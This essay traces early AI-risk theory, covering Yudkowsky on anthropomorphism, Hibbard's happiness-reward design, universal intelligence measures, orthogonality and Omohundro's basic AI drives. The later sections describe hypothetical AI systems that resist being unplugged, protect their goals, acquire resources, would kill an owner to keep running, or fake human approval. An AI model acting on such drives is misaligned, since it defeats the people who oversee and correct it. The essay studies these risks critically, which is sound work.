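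Human-like behaviour can also come from non-human goals. An AI that only wanted to build a 200-foot cheesecake would have good reason to stay friendly with people while they could help or hurt it. Human friends often stay loyal when they no longer gain from it, but this AI would have no reason to. Yudkowsky therefore doubted that treating AIs kindly would be enough to make them safe. Later theorists put much more emphasis on goals like staying friendly, and especially self-protection, that an AI might adopt as a means to almost any other goal.

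He also didn't think that an AI without hatred would be harmless. He called the idea of an AI rebellion "outright silly", because rebellion implies the resentment of a creature whose ancestors competed for food and mates in tribes. He allowed that an AI might try to exterminate humanity, and guaranteed only that it wouldn't make a speech about humans being obsolete. A traffic controller that valued nothing except fast traffic might run over pedestrians because it had no concept that this was bad. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still predicts that a dangerous AI would be indifferent to people rather than hate them.

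### Why the mistake comes so easily

"Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (Yudkowsky, 2006) explains why people expect human motives even from things they know aren't human. Yudkowsky drafted it in 2006 as a chapter for a book that came out in 2008. When he circulated the draft, he asked people to send readers to it instead of to *Creating Friendly AI*.

It starts from the same genetic argument as his 2002 theory of intelligence, that complicated machinery can evolve only if nearly everyone in a species has it. This includes the machinery of emotion. People in every known culture show joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise with the same facial expressions.

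Human brains are so alike that a person can predict what someone else will do by imagining being in their place. This method was reliable for human ancestors because every powerful intelligence they met was another human, so they did not need an instinct for when to stop using it.

Someone who makes this mistake may not notice that they are predicting anything. Yudkowsky's example was the cover of an old science-fiction magazine on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked what giant insects find attractive. The woman looked attractive to him, and he treated this as a fact about her rather than about his own reaction. If challenged, he might argue that an intelligent insect would discover the advantages of soft skin and re-engineer itself to prefer it, but an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. He would be looking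 for reasons to support a conclusion he had already reached, much like the people who insisted that an AI would install a reflex for revenge.

The chapter also describes a "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", the argument that because a superintelligent machine could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. The argument leaves out whether the machine would want to bake them. Yudkowsky found the same gap in arguments that AI will wipe out humanity, or cure diseases, because it could. He thought two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia, so no general statement about what "AIs" want could fill that gap.

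### God, Uncomp and Superman

Yudkowsky's experimental evidence came from a study of how people picture God. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) asked university students what God could do, assuming that God exists. Seventeen of the 18 who answered agreed that God can perform several mental activities at once. None of the 16 who answered a question about location said that God is in one place at a time.

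The students also listened to eight stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy trapped in a river prays for help while God is answering another prayer elsewhere, and God soon moves a rock to free him. After each story, the students heard statements and had about two seconds to decide whether each had appeared in it. Over the whole test, 44 statements concerned ordinary facts and 22 gave God a human limitation, such as having to finish one prayer before starting the next. None of those 22 had appeared in the stories.

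The students judged 86.2% of the ordinary statements correctly, but only 38.8% of the statements about God. In the other 61.2%, they falsely remembered a human limitation.

For a separate group of 15 students, Barrett and Keil replaced God with Uncomp, a computer of the year 4093. Uncomp's sensors cover every square centimetre of the Earth, and it can do many things in many places at once. Fourteen of the students made no mistakes in a quiz on this description. The students then heard the stories and judged only 49.1% of the statements about Uncomp correctly, compared with 81.5% of the ordinary ones. Some remembered Uncomp moving, although the description said it couldn't. Yudkowsky concluded that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still imagine it as one, though not quite as much as they do God.

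His summary left out a later experiment in the same paper, in which 81 students could look back at the stories while answering. The table shows their accuracy on the statements about limitations as a percentage of their accuracy on the ordinary ones, so 100% would mean no special tendency to humanise the character.

| Main character | How students received the story | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
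| God | Heard it once | 45.1% |
| Uncomp | Heard it once | 59.9% |
| Superman | Read it | 46.1% |
| God, whom students had to imagine as "radically different from a human" | Read it | 55.9% |
| God | Read it | 62.2% |
| God, after students had rated a list of God's powers | Read it | 76.6% |
| Three invented beings with godlike powers | Read it, with a description of the beings to consult | 92.5% |

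The general instruction to think of God as very different from a human had no significant effect, but the tendency almost disappeared when students could consult a specific description of an unfamiliar being. This is more encouraging than Yudkowsky's account, because it suggests people can avoid the error when they know how something differs from them and have time to check. It also suggests that a warning about anthropomorphism may not do much on its own.

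Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*, argued that the stories encouraged the mistakes. In the river story, "though" God was answering another prayer, God helped the boy "before long". That wording implies that answering the first prayer might have delayed God's help, so a student who remembers a delay may just have understood the wording correctly. Barrett and Keil's best reply is that students made few such mistakes about the invented beings, who appeared in the same stories. Westh answered that the written descriptions gave those students strong hints in the other direction. He suggested repeating the experiment without the loaded wording, which would be a much better test.

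The study is also limited as evidence for Yudkowsky's purpose because it tested beliefs about location, senses and attention, but not motives. Barrett and Keil did not ask participants whether Uncomp was jealous or wanted revenge, and their description of Uncomp even included a program for emotions. It is reasonable to guess from these results that people also project their motives onto machines, but the study did not measure this.

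### A machine that lives for human happiness

Some designers who rejected human motives still wanted a machine that learned like a human. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had written a book on superintelligent machines, and Goertzel sent a summary of it to SL4 in October 2002. Hibbard wanted machines to "mimic the reinforcement learning of human brains". In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring a reward. Hibbard used "emotions" to mean whatever supplies the reward, and thought copying human emotions would be "suicidal". He wanted human happiness to reward the machine instead, and human unhappiness to count against its behaviour.

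James Rogers, another member of the list, called the claim about brains nonsensical. He wrote that any system that can learn has these properties, and that human brains are not special in this respect. But he agreed that human happiness was a much smarter choice of reward than animal-style emotions. Hibbard replied on 23 October that by "mimic" he had meant only that intelligent machines would have more in common with brains than with existing machines.

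Hibbard did take a more specific idea from the brain. A reward often comes long after the behaviour that led to it, so a learner has to work out which of its many actions was responsible. He believed that consciousness evolved to solve this problem by letting brains simulate events that aren't happening. He expected a superintelligent machine to run similar simulations, using detailed models of billions of people.

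The machine would also need a way to tell when people were happy. In a 2001 paper, Hibbard had proposed that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this recognition permanently into more powerful machines as the source of their reward.

In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of an AI design that would not work as its designers expected. A network that had learned to recognise smiling people might also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligence built to produce as many smiles as possible might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, which would be far easier to make than happy people.

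In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason". He said Yudkowsky's scenario required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. He also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one primitive kind of neural network.

Yudkowsky answered the charge of contradiction in their email exchange of 15 June 2006. He agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell the two kinds of face apart, but said what mattered was whether it would put them in different categories. He imagined giving an AI 15 labelled examples, made up of three smiles and 12 other things, such as dogs and boats. The AI later meets 18 new items, including human smiles, molecular smiley faces and galaxies. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to divide these into smiles and non-smiles,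 and all of them are compatible with the original labels. Most would be bizarre, but "human smiles only" and "anything smile-shaped" are both simple rules. The labels don't show which rule was intended, so even a more powerful computer couldn't work it out from them alone.

He compared this to a well-known story, possibly apocryphal, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The researchers hadn't noticed that all their photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny ones, so their network learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

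Hibbard replied that people largely agree on how to classify things, and that an intelligent machine would learn to match this consensus if it were rewarded for classifying things as humans do. He had already given up the idea of permanent recognition of happiness and, in a 2004 paper, proposed two layers of learning instead. In the first, the machine would be rewarded for agreeing with humans about what counts as happiness. In the second, its actions would be rewarded according to its current understanding of happiness. Because the machine would keep learning, its makers could correct a bad definition.

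Yudkowsky thought the new version had the same flaw as the old one, because a machine designed to seek people's agreement might fill the world with microscopic loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!". Hibbard listed further safeguards, which Yudkowsky compared to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. One was to have the machine count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it could not improve its score by killing miserable people.

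Yudkowsky was right that there is no contradiction in a machine understanding that a smiley face isn't a happy person and still preferring smiley faces, if its training made it value the shape. Hibbard reasonably expected an intelligent machine to tell a drawing of a smile from a living person, and modern AI systems do so easily. But he also assumed, mistakenly, that a machine clever enough to know what people mean would care about what they mean.

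Yudkowsky's example shows that a disastrous rule can fit the labels, but not how likely a machine built on reinforcement learning is to adopt it. Hibbard's revision was an improvement, because a machine that keeps learning from people can discover that they don't count smiley faces as happiness, whereas one with a fixed definition has no reason to correct it. This helps only while people can still correct the machine, and only if it treats their agreement as evidence about happiness. If it values the agreement itself, it has a motive to fake it. Hibbard's proposal did not explain how to ensure that the machine would learn to treat agreement as evidence rather than as the goal.

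### Human design without human desires

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky accused Hibbard of predicting the machine's behaviour by imagining himself in its place. Although Hibbard had explicitly refused to give his machine human emotions, he still expected it to draw the boundaries of "happiness" roughly where people do. People find those boundaries natural partly because they have similar brains and concerns, which the machine would not share.

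Yudkowsky had divided the human mind in a similar way. *Creating Friendly AI* rejected human selfishness and resentment as models for AI, but its account of how an AI would think relied on a forerunner of his 2002 design, whose senses and concepts were modelled on human ones. By June 2006 he could hardly name a positive proposal in the paper that he still considered correct, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other people's ideas.

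His two positions were consistent. If a machine has only the adaptations that somebody gives it, designers can avoid vengefulness by leaving it out, but they must deliberately build concepts and mental imagery if, as he believed, an AI needs them. However, he was more suspicious of human motives than of the structure of human thought. He felt free to discard revenge because he explained it by the particular circumstances of human ancestors. The human arrangement of senses, concepts and thoughts evolved in the same ancestors. He had proposed a useful job for each level, but he had no other kind of mind with which to check whether the job required that arrangement. Rogers was more even-handed in 2002, since he saw no reason to copy either the brain's way of learning or its emotions.

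## Why did Yudkowsky stop using the human mind as his starting point?

Yudkowsky had only the human mind to work from, but within a year or two of his 2002 paper he stopped treating it as the starting point for an AI. By his own account, he changed his mind because of his attempt to write a science-fiction story, not because of an experiment or a failed program.

Yudkowsky told this story in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, and warned readers that his memory was unreliable. He wasn't sure of the order of events, or even the year, and people who were there had already corrected him once. He also couldn't stand rereading his old writing. Some of it survives in the SL4 archive, and it supports parts of his account and complicates others.

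### Emil Gilliam's question

After Yudkowsky posted the draft of his paper online in April 2002, a reader named Emil Gilliam told him that his view of AI looked much like his view of intelligence. The paper described five levels of organisation in human thought and did not propose different ones for AI. Gilliam asked whether Yudkowsky was keeping too close to the human model.

This question was awkward for Yudkowsky, who considered the human mind "just a hack coughed up by natural selection". He called the alternative a "Completely Alien Mind Design", or CAMD. He replied that such a design might be possible in theory but was probably too difficult for human engineers, because they couldn't understand something so alien while building it.

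His emails to Goertzel that spring show the same attachment to the human model. Goertzel believed that people make new concepts by mixing the contents of old ones. On 13 April, Yudkowsky doubted this and wrote that an AI shouldn't "start off doing it that way" either. He thought an AI's new concepts should come through perception, an idea he had taken from his theory of the human mind. On 4 May, he allowed that mixing concepts might be worth trying in an AI, as long as the rest of the complex machinery was still there.

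The May email also helps explain his reply to Gilliam. Yudkowsky told Goertzel that Novamente felt "alien" to him and that he found it very hard to work out how a mind with such components would behave. He seems to have sincerely believed that unfamiliar minds are difficult to reason about. But he also conceded that Novamente's symbolic statements might be much easier to picture than the "immense amount of interlocking mental machinery" behind a real thought. If so, the humanlike design was harder to understand, and engineers who can build only what they understand should have preferred Goertzel's. Yudkowsky's better reason for keeping the human levels was that he thought each of them was necessary.

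By 2008 he regarded his reply to Gilliam as an excuse, one he had since heard many times from other people. He thought that someone who really understands a thing can usually rebuild it in almost any shape. People who don't understand flight suppose that a flying machine needs feathers, because they can't imagine one that isn't built like a bird.

This is true of flight, because engineers who understand lift can build a glider, a biplane or a helicopter. But nobody understood intelligence in 2002, so nobody could rebuild it in another shape. Yudkowsky's later argument shows that the difficulty came from ignorance rather than from the design being alien, but not that an alien design was within reach. Ignorance was just as much of a problem for the humanlike design, since Yudkowsky could not explain in his own paper how to form the concepts that design relied on.

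Yudkowsky replaced a theory of a mind's parts with a definition of what a mind accomplishes. *My Naturalistic Awakening* doesn't offer a feasible CAMD, so a commenter reasonably asked whether he had one and whether he now thought engineers could create one.

### A third example

In 2002, Yudkowsky had been comparing natural selection, which produces complicated designs without foresight by trying everything out in reality, with human intelligence, which produces them by looking ahead and trying things out in imagination. In 2008 he still thought this difference was important, and it annoyed him when people called both processes "evolutionary". But he had treated them as the only two possibilities, which he compared to thinking that all fruit is either apples or strawberries.

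His story involved something that was neither, a physical effect that worked across time and allowed only certain outcomes. If outcome C has to happen, then so does an earlier event B that leads to it, and so does A, which leads to B. For example, if a letter is bound to arrive on Friday, somebody has to deliver it and somebody has to post it before that, although the effect involves no knowledge of letters or people.

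Yudkowsky never finished the story, but he compared this effect to the Outcome Pump, an imaginary time machine he had described in a 2007 essay. The machine keeps resetting the world until a chosen outcome occurs. In his example, a fire traps an old woman in a building, and her child sets the machine to move her as far as possible from the building's centre. The building explodes and throws her body clear.

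| Process | How it reaches an outcome | Does it look ahead? | Is it real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence | Imagines the results of several actions and chooses one | Yes | Yes |
| Natural selection | Keeps whatever has reproduced best so far | No | Yes |
| The device in the story | Rules out every history that ends differently | No | No |

All three steer the future into a small part of the range of possible outcomes. Yudkowsky called anything that does this an optimisation process, whether or not it has a mind.

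He later proposed a way to measure it. Someone ranks all the possible outcomes from best to worst and asks how few are at least as good as the one that occurred:

optimisation in bits = log₂(possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

A process that finds the single best of 1,024 arrangements has achieved 10 bits of optimisation. A car scores far higher, because almost any other arrangement of its atoms would be useless for travel. Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence as optimisation divided by the resources used. By that standard natural selection is stupid, because it needed far more time and material than human engineers do. This holds even though it produced butterflies, which people can't yet build. Yudkowsky had used a similar standard in his 2002 argument with Goertzel, when he judged patterns by how few resources they needed to give useful answers.

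Many AI researchers already defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which sounds similar to calling it an optimisation process. Yudkowsky thought the difference was important because people who hear the word "goal" imagine somebody who wants something. They may then wonder whether an AI will become wise enough to choose better goals, or will realise that its programmers meant something else. Neither question makes sense for the Outcome Pump, which has no way to represent the fact that the child wanted the woman alive.

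As a theory of minds, however, this has a gap, because only one of Yudkowsky's three examples is a mind. He had written in his 2002 paper that even two kinds of mind would be too few to reveal a pattern. The fictional device can show that his definition doesn't depend on foresight or desire, but it can't show which parts a real AI would need. Natural selection is much better evidence, because it actually produced eyes and brains without senses, concepts or thoughts of its own. But it took hundreds of millions of years, so it doesn't show that a fast and efficient optimiser can also do without them.

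The idea was also less new to people who had started from mathematics. Hutter's AIXI already chose actions by their expected reward and had no humanlike parts. One commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* didn't see why the idea was important, and guessed this was because he had always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms. Another objected that not every mind is an optimisation process.

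### When did he change his mind?

The SL4 archive suggests that the idea took time to develop. In *Rationality, intelligence, evolution*, dated 18 September 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote of "nonaccidental achievement within any physical process". This phrase covers natural selection as well as minds, but he still defined the achievement as development towards a goal. By January 2004, a message on the list described intelligence as "a vastly faster optimization process" than natural selection. Perry Metzger, another member, quoted the phrase to disagree with it, arguing that companies and societies evolve too and that competition would shape the future as it had the past.

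In his memoir, Yudkowsky also complained that he had missed the fatal flaw in his 1997 design for six years. That points to about 2003, which fits the emails. One commenter thought that most of the change had come about a year earlier than the essay implied, and remembered being very relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* came out in late 2000 or early 2001. Both memories may be accurate, since the commenter may have been thinking of Yudkowsky's decision to take safety seriously, which came before his new idea of what a mind is.

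### Any goal at all

*Creating Friendly AI* had already warned that a machine with badly chosen goals might kill people. But in 2001, Yudkowsky still recommended Friendly AI partly as a precaution. He thought designers who didn't know whether a design would be Friendly should choose one they knew would be. He wasn't sure that a superintelligence could devote itself to turning everything within its reach into paperclips.

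The idea of an optimisation process removed this doubt. He now pictured an AI as having a model that links each possible action to its likely outcomes, and a utility function U that gives each outcome a score. The standard way to combine them is to choose the action a with the highest expected score:

expected score of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The AI's knowledge of the world is in P and its preferences are in U, so a programmer can change the preferences without changing the knowledge. A machine that knows enough chemistry to cure diseases can use the same knowledge to make paperclips. The calculation includes no test of whether the highest-scoring outcome is worth having.

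Yudkowsky then looked back at the goal system he had designed in 1997. He concluded that, as far as the design made sense at all, it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. A machine with this goal system would have turned everything it could reach into tools that help with almost any goal, such as computers and stores of energy, without ever having a goal to use them for.

Nick Bostrom made the main point to Yudkowsky years before Yudkowsky accepted its full consequences. In December 1998, Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom answered that an AI could be highly intelligent without having any motive to act morally. Perhaps Yudkowsky found this easier to accept once he stopped imagining the AI as someone who might come to see what was right.

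*The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, applies the same thinking to the space of possible minds, meaning all the ways a mind could work. Human minds are a tiny part of this space. Yudkowsky held that almost any logically consistent property a person could imagine belongs to at least one possible mind.

That claim is about what could exist, so it is much weaker than a forecast. Engineers do not pick minds from this space at random, and their methods may reach only a small part of it. The formula above shows that a very capable machine could pursue a worthless goal. How likely someone is to build such a machine depends on how developers set its preferences, and in Yudkowsky's memoir they simply put in a utility function.

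### Building a mind without understanding it

Yudkowsky assumed that people must understand a mind to build it, both in his reply to Gilliam and when he later rejected that reply. In 2002 he said engineers couldn't build an alien mind because they wouldn't understand it. In 2008 he said that once they understood intelligence, they could build it in almost any form.

Developers of neural networks found a way round this. Training automatically adjusts a network's connections, often billions of them, so nobody decides what each connection should do or which concepts the network should form. People can therefore produce a mind that no one designed in detail or fully understands.

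There were good reasons to consider this possibility in 2002. Natural selection, Yudkowsky's own example, had produced human intelligence without understanding anything. De Garis was already evolving circuits that he thought were too complex for engineers to design. Hibbard believed that intelligent behaviour "cannot be programmed" and that machines would have to learn it.

Yudkowsky knew about such methods but had dismissed them as "generic". He told Goertzel in an email of 14 April 2002 that a process of this kind usually solves only "a tiny fraction of special cases" of a problem, and that evolution makes up for this with an unreasonable amount of computing power. Goertzel was more willing to call these methods intelligent but agreed that they used too many resources.

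With the computers of the time, they were right about the cost. To carry out GPT-3's 10²³ training operations at 2 billion a second, a processor of 2002 would have needed

10²³ ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 5 × 10¹³ seconds

or about 1.6 million years. By 2020, companies could buy enough fast processors to do it in a reasonable time. The objection to building minds this way had depended on the price of computing, which was falling quickly, as the brain forecasters kept pointing out.

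Yudkowsky's reply to Gilliam makes more sense as a warning about safety. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a participant who thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". (A kluge is a clumsy patchwork that works.) The participant thought that anyone planning for safety from the beginning would build something very different, because a safety-critical system needs guarantees about how it will behave. On this view, people need to understand an AI to trust it, even if they can build it without understanding it. In 2002 Yudkowsky had treated engineers' ignorance as an obstacle that would stop them from building an alien mind, but their ignorance is more dangerous if they can build one anyway.

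### How much should old mistakes count?

Yudkowsky's early work became controversial again in June 2022. By then he was extremely pessimistic about humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the risks and governance of AI, thought many people were giving this opinion too much weight. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum called "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates", he listed predictions that Yudkowsky had got wrong or made too confidently. His examples included the 2002 theory of intelligence, whose successor was apparently supposed to let a small group build an AGI.

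Garfinkel advised people not to give Yudkowsky's views far more weight than those of the next dozen people they might trust, though he did not tell them to ignore Yudkowsky. He also advised them to allow that Yudkowsky's risk estimates might be too high.

Someone who had followed Yudkowsky on SL4 since about 2003 replied that the success of neural networks doesn't refute the 2002 theory, because Yudkowsky had said that other approaches would be extremely dangerous when they worked, not that they couldn't work. Garfinkel answered that nobody had built anything significant on the theory in all the years since, and that it didn't look like a promising but slower route. He also thought, though he wasn't certain, that Yudkowsky had once considered neural networks both less powerful and less safe than his preferred methods.

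The 2002 emails support Garfinkel here. When Yudkowsky contrasted "generic" methods with "general" ones, he was talking about how well they solve problems, and he didn't mention danger. His defender is right that he never ruled out neural networks, but he clearly expected little from them.

The same defender argued that Yudkowsky's influence should count in his favour, because other people had moved towards his view. Hardly anyone had worried about AI in the 1990s, but by 2022 whole organisations worked on the problem. Garfinkel replied with an imaginary forecaster who in 2020 gives a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia then invades Ukraine, and most people raise their estimates, though these stay much closer to zero than to 50%. The forecaster has noticed something that others missed, but 50% may still be far too high. Garfinkel's reply is a good answer to the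 claim that Yudkowsky's influence shows his estimates to be accurate, though Yudkowsky still deserves credit for raising the alarm early.

Another commenter thought it unfair to use predictions that were more than twenty years old and publicly disowned by Yudkowsky. The commenter said Garfinkel had conflated two different faults, being wrong when young and making too few testable predictions later. But he agreed that non-experts should rely on several well-chosen experts, not just the founder of the field.

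Yudkowsky deserves some credit for retracting his view publicly, and *My Naturalistic Awakening* is unusually frank. But the essay also describes how the mistake lasted. Gilliam noticed the similarity between the AI and the human mind soon after the draft appeared, but Yudkowsky had a clever answer and kept the design, probably for months. This is a reason to be careful with his more recent arguments when they are clever but untested.

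His mistakes also matter more for some of his opinions than for others. The claim that a capable machine could pursue a goal no human would want doesn't depend on the design he abandoned, and he became sure of it only when he gave that design up. But estimating the risk also requires predicting how people will build AI and how quickly it will improve, and his early record is worst on those subjects.

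## Were the theories that replaced it free of human assumptions?

Yudkowsky's new definition covered what a process accomplishes and left out how it thinks or feels. Between about 2007 and 2012, other theorists also moved away from human psychology. They wrote a formula for intelligence, treated human minds as a small part of a much larger set of possible minds, and tried to show that having a goal was enough to produce dangerous behaviour. Anger, pride and fear play no part in these theories. But critics thought the theories still assumed a kind of human, the perfectly rational agent of economics.

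### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter, who designed AIXI, wanted a measure that would work for a person, a fly or a chess program. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, reduced them to the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then defined each part of this phrase mathematically.

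They couldn't assume that every agent understands instructions, so they borrowed a method from animal training. The environment sends the agent a reward along with each observation, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning the rule that turns everything it has observed and done into its next action.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
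- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue would get a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would do especially well either, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

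Two of their example environments show how the formula works. In the switching game, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and earns 2^(−k) in round k if its choice differs from the previous one. In the other game, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there earns 2^(−k−4) in round k. Climbing earns nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down and earns 2^(−k).

Imagine two agents. Alternator switches every time in the first game but never climbs the slide. Climber never switches but climbs whenever it can. If they play forever, their total rewards are:

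| Agent | Switching game | Slide |
|---|---|---|
| Alternator | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Climber | 0 | 1/3 |

Suppose that the shortest program for the switching game is 3 bits long and the one for the slide is 5 bits. (Real programs would be much longer.) The weights are then 1/8 and 1/32, and if these were the only environments, the scores would be

Alternator: (1/8 × 1/2) + (1/32 × 1/16) ≈ 0.064

Climber: (1/8 × 0) + (1/32 × 1/3) ≈ 0.010

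So Alternator is about six times as intelligent as Climber.

### Which computer?

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. On a computer with a built-in instruction for slides, the slide might need only 3 bits and the switching game 5. Alternator would then score about 0.023 and Climber about 0.042, reversing their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

Someone therefore has to choose a reference computer before K has a definite value. Switching to another computer changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which is harmless in many uses. But each bit of change doubles or halves a weight, so the switch can change which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter called their measure "in no way anthropocentric", yet they admitted this problem and knew of no elegant solution. They expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference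 computer was simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any program, including one that does nothing, there is a reference computer on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. They constructed such a computer by giving a very short description to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. AIXI gets the top score on its own reference computer but can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". They considered these computers unnatural, but nobody had found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

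Human judgement also affects how the formula weights environments. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they thought an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations, and they cited intelligence tests in support. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to measure performance across many environments but rejects this reason for the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that don't.

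Legg and Hutter also refused to take resources into account, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to. They argued that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. This argument appeals to how people ordinarily use the word "intelligent".

These are serious problems for a universal measure, but they aren't anthropomorphism in the old sense, because the formula doesn't give a machine human emotions or human-like memory. A more important assumption for safety is that an intelligent system is a single agent with one stream of actions and a goal to maximise.

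### People in one corner of the map

In 1984, the computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed studying the space of possible minds systematically. Ball (2022) quotes his starting point, "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind". Sloman expected to find many separate divisions in this space, instead of either a single boundary between things with minds and things without them or a smooth scale. A researcher would then ask which abilities a system has, rather than how close it comes to being a person.

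*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) made the space of possible minds more precise by treating every mind as a program. There are then infinitely many minds, since there is no limit to the number of programs. But someone still has to decide which programs count as minds, and the only uncontroversial examples are people and some other animals.

The idea is most useful against claims that every intelligent machine must have some human trait, because one possible exception refutes them. Like Yudkowsky's version, it is much less useful for forecasting.

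### Any intelligence with any goal

Bostrom applied this reasoning to goals in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. He allowed for exceptions partly because a very simple mind might be unable to represent a complicated goal.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a machine could have a great deal of this skill without caring about people. Some people object that a truly intelligent machine would see that filling the world with paperclips is pointless. Anyone who thinks that intelligence includes moral wisdom can call the skill something else, and Bostrom's claim stays the same. His definition makes the thesis hard to deny, but the thesis doesn't establish whether the methods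 developers actually use tend to produce decent goals, terrible ones or none.

### The chess robot

If almost any goal is possible, it might seem that nobody can predict what an unfamiliar AI would do. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that some behaviour is predictable anyway, because it helps with nearly every goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, presented the idea at an AGI conference in March 2008, using a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess:

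1. The robot can predict the results of its actions, and it chooses the actions that lead to the most wins.
2. If someone unplugs it, it won't win any more games, so it tries to prevent this.
3. More computers, energy and materials would help it win more games, so it tries to get them.
4. If someone changed its goal to draughts, it would win fewer games of chess, so it protects its present goal.

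*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the second step. If the robot's owner will keep trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to kill the owner, and nothing in its goal of winning at chess counts against doing so.

Suppose the robot could either win five more games before its owner unplugs it, or spend that time on a plan with a 1% chance of keeping it running for another 10,000 wins. The plan is worth 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 expected wins, so the robot chooses it even though it has no fear of death. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk, Omohundro said that such a machine would "behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", a comparison only with how a sociopath acts.

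The argument also depends on the details of the goal. A robot whose goal covers only its current game has no reason to resist being unplugged afterwards. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists other exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Omohundro himself said that these tendencies appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

One of the exceptions in the talk involves revenge. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with the observation that an AI might give itself a desire to retaliate, even when retaliating would harm it, and then show this desire to its opponents to deter them. Yudkowsky's 2001 argument against a reflex for revenge doesn't cover this case, because the threat works only if opponents know that the AI will carry it out even when retaliating isn't worthwhile.

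Omohundro also needed a reason to expect AIs to resemble his robot, and he took one from economics. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and keep ending up where they started. According to Omohundro, the expected utility theorem shows that an agent can avoid such losses only by behaving as if it gave every outcome a score and maximised the expected score. He thought that competition pushes people and animals partway towards this behaviour, and that an AI able to inspect and rewrite itself would go further.

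Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objected that the argument didn't apply to real machines, because existing AIs ran algorithms and were not "goal seeking systems" at all. This is fair for a program like Deep Blue, which searched through board positions and had no representation of being switched off. But Omohundro was describing a machine that models the world and its own future. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone will build one.

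### Is every mind an optimiser?

A commenter called Roko raised a similar problem in 2008 in response to *My Naturalistic Awakening*. Roko agreed that people should think about minds as physical processes, but thought Yudkowsky had then assumed that every mind maximises a utility function. Roko knew of no evidence that minds which modify themselves tend to become utility maximisers, and warned against building one just because it is easy to describe mathematically.

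Another commenter, Richard, asked for an example of a mind that doesn't maximise utility. Roko imagined a world that can be in only two states, A and B, and a program that alternates between them forever. If A has the higher score, the program shouldn't leave it, and if B does, it shouldn't go back to A. A third commenter, Shane, suggested giving a score of 1 to the whole history in which A and B alternate and 0 to every other history, so that the program maximises utility perfectly.

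Roko replied that by this standard every agent is trivially a maximiser, because someone can always give the highest score to whatever the agent does. A commenter called Carl answered that standard theories do score whole histories, because some things people value, such as pleasure, take time and can't be judged from a snapshot of the world.

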